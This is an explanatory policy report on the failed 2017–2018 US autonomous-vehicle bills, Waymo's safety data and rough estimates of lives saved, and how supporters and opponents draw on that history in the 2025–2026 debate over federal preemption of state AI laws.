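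Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA's 2021 order requires. For human drivers, it uses police records from the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported, though this national estimate may not fit each city. The human figures exclude freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The results may not apply to country roads or to other companies' cars.

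Waymo has an interest in the outcome, but an outside review supports the same conclusion. The newsletter Understanding AI examined the company's reports on all 45 crashes between mid-February and mid-August 2025 that injured someone or set off an airbag. Driving mistakes contributed to 41 of them, and the other driver seemed mostly or wholly responsible in 37 of those 41. The Waymo was not moving in 24 of the crashes. However, the review relied on Waymo's own descriptions, and it assessed fault rather than the crash rate.

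A rough calculation shows how many lives the larger exemptions might have saved. It needs four inputs:

- **Cars:** the House bill would have capped exempted vehicles at 100,000 per manufacturer.
- **Distance:** Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. Spread over the estimated fleet there, that is about 60,000 miles per car per year.
- **Deaths with human drivers:** the Congressional Research Service gives an estimate of 39,345 road deaths in 2024. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles that year, so the rate was about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.
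- **Reduction:** Waymo's 82% and 95% serve as low and high estimates. Both measure injuries, because deaths are too rare to compare directly. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three over Waymo's whole 271.3 million miles.

| Fleet | Cars | Miles a year | Expected deaths with human drivers | Lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's estimated fleet, September 2026 | 3,600 | 0.2 billion | 2.6 | about 2 |
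| One manufacturer at the House cap | 100,000 | 6 billion | 72 | 59–68 |
| Five manufacturers at the House cap | 500,000 | 30 billion | 360 | 295–342 |

Even the estimates in the last row are less than 1% of annual road deaths. All the estimates are generous because they assume that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a human. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California that quarter had no rider aboard. If only the miles with riders replaced human driving, the low estimate for one manufacturer would fall from 59 to about 25.

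The bills also probably would not have put these fleets on the road. The Eno Center for Transportation points out that no company was running a commercial driverless service in 2018. Most driverless cars since then have kept their steering wheels and pedals, so they comply with the federal standards and need no exemption. By March 2026, NHTSA had granted only one exemption of the kind the bills would have expanded, to the delivery company Nuro, and was considering another for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The old limit of 2,500 exempt vehicles a year therefore did not keep fleets small, although a higher limit might have encouraged more companies to design cars without manual controls.

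Supporters have a better argument over the long term. If every vehicle in the country eventually became 82% safer, about 32,000 fewer people would die each year, so each month of delay caused by the bills' failure would mean about 2,700 more deaths. This argument depends entirely on the length of the delay, which nobody has measured. It also assumes that Waymo's results would hold on every kind of road and for every manufacturer.

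### The bills return

Robert Latta, who had managed the House bill in 2017, introduced a new SELF DRIVE Act in June 2021, but it never got out of committee. *States and cities confront self-driving cars as Congress idles* (Lee, 2024) reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee had held seven hearings on the subject since 2016 and that the parties remained far apart.

Latta tried again in February 2026 with H.R. 7390. The bill would override state and local rules that wholly or partly prohibit AVs, provided the manufacturer has developed a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The bill would also set up a national crash database and stop states from demanding duplicate reports. Like the AV START Act, it makes preemption depend on a document from the manufacturer.

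The new bill lacked the unanimous support of 2017. In February, a subcommittee of the Energy and Commerce Committee voted 12–11 to send H.R. 7390 to the full committee. The full committee had approved the first SELF DRIVE Act 54–0, though that vote came at a later stage in the process.

One reason for the change is that AVs are now on the streets, so more lawmakers hear about them from constituents. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that city officials took their complaints about Waymo to Washington in the summer of 2026, after traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power cut. Critics have also raised objections beyond those of 2018. Edward Markey, one of the senators who blocked the AV START Act, now questions companies' use of remote staff, some of them abroad, to assist the cars.

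As in 2018, supporters have looked for a larger bill to attach the measure to. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, called the renewal of federal transport programmes a perfect opportunity, but Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, said that Congress must handle AVs separately. In May 2026 the leaders of the House transportation committee introduced their renewal bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which would authorise $580 billion over five years, according to *NACo Legislative Analysis* (National Association of Counties, 2026). Unlike both 2017 bills, it would preempt state rules for driverless trucks. States were writing such rules that summer amid public wariness and lawsuits, as Chenoweth (2026) reported in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*.

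At the end of June, the counties' association was still urging the House to vote on the transport legislation. Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

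## How each side uses the episode in the fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI, a much broader step than the one it took for self-driving cars in 2017. The ban would have covered many state laws on self-driving cars, so safety groups and unions had a direct interest in it. Some supporters of preemption cite the failure of the 2017 bills as a warning about leaving a new technology to the states.

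### From the moratorium to the 2026 draft

The House put the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republican tax and spending bill it passed on 22 May 2025. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) lists the exceptions, which would have let states keep laws that mainly helped companies deploy AI and laws that treated AI the same as other technology doing a comparable job.

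A general ban on deceptive selling would therefore have survived. But Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, judged that the moratorium would probably void an Illinois law against discriminatory AI in hiring and a Utah law requiring companies to disclose some uses of generative AI. Haykel works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

Because the moratorium was in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority, it would not have needed 60 votes. AV START's sponsors had no easy way to test whether they had that many. But the Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions from a reconciliation bill if they have little to do with the budget.

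On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee replaced the direct ban with a condition that states regulating AI would lose federal broadband money. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) reports that later versions cut the period from ten years to five and changed the exceptions. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Republicans tried again that November, circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Bullock describes a last-minute attempt to put it in the must-pass annual defence bill. The attempt failed, as the same tactic had in 2018, when the sponsors of AV START tried it with aviation and spending bills.

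In December 2025 President Trump used an executive order to discourage states from regulating AI. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot itself repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since the order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more six months after Trump's warning.

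In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the next proposal, a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law on disclosing training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also replace California, New York and Illinois laws on the safety of the most advanced models with federal rules that state attorneys general could enforce.

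In return, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

Three Republicans and three Democrats released the draft together, but other House Democrats opposed it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden state AI laws. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027, so a preemption bill will need their support. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts more congressional oversight of AI.

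### What the moratorium would have done to state car laws

Obernolte, who chaired the House AI task force, told a House subcommittee on 26 June 2025 that the 2025 moratorium would let more self-driving vehicles onto roads across the country, according to Bloomberg Government's *Self-Driving Cars Seen Benefiting From AI Rule Pause in Tax Bill* (2025).

Opponents agreed that the moratorium would apply to AVs and objected for that reason. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, pointed out that no federal standard ensured the performance of automated driving systems. In *Advocates Urges You to Oppose the AI Moratorium Language*, she asked Congress not to undermine state protections in the meantime. Her group also opposed a 29 June compromise version of the moratorium.

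The Teamsters, which represents truck drivers, worried about jobs as well as safety. In *'Big, beautiful' bill could give a free pass for Big Tech* (2025), the union's president, Sean O'Brien, accused technology companies of wanting driverless trucks on the roads without oversight. He argued that they wanted the moratorium because states had begun writing bills on driverless vehicles and workplace automation. The union's rail affiliate, BLET, feared states would also lose the power to pass safety laws on railway technology that uses AI. The Teamsters had more at stake than in 2017, because both car bills excluded heavy trucks and the moratorium did not.

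Wimbish warned in the American Prospect in June 2025 that the moratorium would erase the only laws in America governing the use of driverless cars. This overstates the effect. Ordinary traffic laws apply to every vehicle, so they would have survived, as would NHTSA's recall powers and its crash reporting order. The moratorium's exception for laws that help companies deploy AI would probably have saved the parts of the Florida and Texas laws that opened roads to driverless cars.

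The moratorium mainly threatened the special conditions that states attach to AVs, such as California's testing and deployment permits. Wimbish cites another, Tennessee's requirement of at least $5 million in liability insurance. Where a single law both permitted AVs and set conditions for them, a court would have had to decide whether to judge the law as a whole or clause by clause. If it judged clause by clause, companies could have kept operating under the law without meeting its conditions.

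Even for cars, the moratorium would have displaced more state law than the SELF DRIVE Act of 2017 would have, because that bill expressly preserved state rules on insurance, registration and licensing. The 2026 draft largely takes cars out of the dispute, because state self-driving car laws mostly govern how companies operate vehicles, not how they develop AI models. The fight over cars has moved back to separate legislation, including the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026.

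### The supporters' lesson

In the free-market R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer, a fellow at the institute, use the failed bills as a lesson for AI.

Frazier and Thierer describe the preemption in the 2017 bills as minimal, covering only the design, construction and performance of AVs and leaving states to regulate road safety much as before. But safety groups, unions, trial lawyers and insurers opposed the bills, and some safety advocates warned that the public would become "crash test dummies". Congress passed none of the bills, and Frazier and Thierer believe the delay led to avoidable deaths, because AVs have proved safer than human drivers. They cite more than 278,000 road deaths from 2018 to 2024, though they do not blame the bills' opponents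 for all of them.

They think the states are about to repeat the mistake with AI. More than 1,500 state AI proposals were pending when they wrote, and in their view many are based on the assumption that the status quo is safe and don't account for what people lose when a useful technology arrives late. They also argue that AI needs national rules more than most products do, because one state's law can shape how models used across the country are developed. They warn that China could overtake the United States by giving its companies more consistent rules.

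They propose that Congress stop states from regulating the training, evaluation and launch of leading models. This proposal is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium and similar to the distinction Obernolte and Trahan drew between developing AI and using it.

Some of their history is wrong. They write that the effort "fell apart in 2017", but that year the House passed its bill and a Senate committee approved the Senate's. The Senate bill died in December 2018, after a year of negotiation. Their account omits that year and the objections that did most to block the bill. Five senators had asked for an end date on preemption, and a wider group had fought over forced arbitration. Neither demand was based on a belief that driverless cars were dangerous. Dianne Feinstein fits their account better, because she did not want untested AVs on the freeways.

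Frazier and Thierer also write as if lawmakers had ignored clear evidence that AVs were safer. But no company was running a commercial driverless service in 2018, and the best evidence comes from miles Waymo has driven since.

The figure of 278,000 deaths covers everyone who died on the roads in those seven years. Even on generous assumptions, five manufacturers running the largest fleets the House bill allowed would have saved only a few hundred lives a year. Frazier and Thierer make a stronger point when they say that delay does harm and that opponents of a new technology seldom have to account for it. Waymo's safety record supports them, at least in the cities where it operates.

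Senator Ted Cruz has pressed for national AV legislation and also supports a moratorium on state AI laws. He asked witnesses about a moratorium at a hearing in May 2025 and later said he would put a ten-year one in his own AI bill.

### The opponents' lesson

Opponents of AI preemption argue that if Congress displaces state rules before federal ones exist, nobody regulates the technology. The five senators made the same objection to AV START in 2018. Chase raised a similar one in 2025, when she opposed the moratorium because there were no federal standards for AVs. She did not mention the earlier bills in her statement, so the parallel is an inference from the two sets of documents.

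*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026), a law journal article, also mentions AVs only in passing and never names the 2017 bills. Hung objects that the moratorium would have halted state regulation without offering a federal substitute or naming an agency to write one. Hung argues that states respond to harms their residents report, and that their different remedies give Congress evidence for later national rules. However, Hung overstates the moratorium's reach by writing that it left its main terms undefined and barred state laws regardless of their aim. The House text defined all three types of technology it covered and exempted laws that helped companies deploy AI.

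*The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, tested the idea of learning from the states by using state AV laws passed since 2010 as a case study for AI policy. It found that the laws differed widely. Florida, for example, exempted people operating AVs from its ban on using wireless devices at the wheel, while California kept restrictions. Such differences cost companies money, because they must learn and comply with each state's rules, and uncertainty can put off investors. But the differences also let states copy what works and drop what does not.

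Texas also changed course later, tightening its loose rules on self-driving cars in 2025. State experiments have been less useful on privacy. By 2023, Mallinson and colleagues had found only five states with laws on the data that vehicles collect, and two of those laws did not specifically mention AVs. They concluded that experiments help states learn but that more consistent rules would help the industry grow, so either side of the preemption fight can cite them.

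The argument came up again over the 2026 draft. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that states had been a backstop while Congress stalled, and that the draft would turn a floor for AI rules into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, said a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it preempts. Though critical of the draft, he praised its focus on catastrophic risk.

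### The car bills and the AI proposals side by side

| | Car bills, 2017 | House moratorium, 2025 | Obernolte–Trahan draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing federal regulator | NHTSA | None dedicated to AI | None dedicated to AI |
| Duties on companies | Safety filings and cybersecurity plans | None | Public risk frameworks and audits for large developers |
| State law displaced | Rules on AV design, construction or performance | Most laws that single out AI | Laws specifically on developing AI models |
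| End date | None fixed | Ten years | Three years |
| Support at the outset | 54–0 in House committee, then voice votes | Passed the House in a Republican budget bill | Six sponsors, three from each party, but early Democratic opposition |
| Legislative route | Ordinary bills, later offered as additions to larger ones | Budget reconciliation | Discussion draft of an ordinary bill |

The 2026 draft resembles the car bills more than the moratorium does. It offers companies relief from state rules in return for new federal duties, and it separates what companies build from how people use it, much as car law separates the vehicle from the driver. It also has the fixed end date that the five senators wanted in 2018.

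The moratorium had an end date too, and the Senate still rejected it almost unanimously. The end date limited how long the gap in regulation could last, but the moratorium did nothing to fill it. Ten years is also a long time in AI. Bullock thinks even three years may be too long and suggests two.

### Does Congress usually replace what it preempts?

Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a history published by the Carnegie Endowment. One of its examples is vehicle emissions. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, and the auto industry asked for national standards once New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own. Congress authorized federal emissions rules in 1965 but did not override most state rules until 1967, when it let California seek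 permission to keep its own.

Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the best time to preempt is after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched. They do not discuss the 2017 bills, but by this measure Congress was early, because the Congressional Budget Office found that states were not yet regulating how AVs were designed or performed. They also consider the deployment of self-driving cars suited to state policymaking, and see a stronger case for federal rules on developing large AI models.

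Congress also has a constitutional reason to replace state laws rather than only block them. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress cannot forbid states to legislate in a field unless the federal law also regulates the private actors involved. The car bills would have met this test easily, because they imposed duties on manufacturers. The moratorium was more open to challenge, though its defenders could have argued that it gave AI companies a federal right to operate free of state AI rules. The Court has interpreted a similar ban on state airline regulation that way.

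That airline law is the supporters' main historical precedent. In 1978 Congress reduced federal control of airlines and barred states from regulating their "rates, routes, or services". Frazier and Thierer also cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access without creating a federal tax in its place. They add that the AI moratorium would have left general laws on consumer protection, civil rights and defective products in force.

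These precedents show that Congress can preempt state law without writing new rules, and Bullock accepts that this is sometimes wise. But he argues that Congress should do so only when it has decided that neither the federal government nor the states should regulate a narrow, well-understood subject. The airline law dealt with prices and routes. It left states free to make rules on damaged luggage, airport zoning and much else, and federal regulation of flight safety continued. By contrast, most supporters of the AI moratorium said that a federal framework would come later, not that AI should go unregulated. Bullock objects that a ban on state laws would weaken the pressure on Congress to write that framework and would stop everyone from learning which state rules work.

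By Bullock's criteria, the car bills fall between the airline law and the moratorium. They covered one product and left an experienced regulator in charge of it. But Congress expected NHTSA to write rules for automated driving later, rather than deciding that none were needed.
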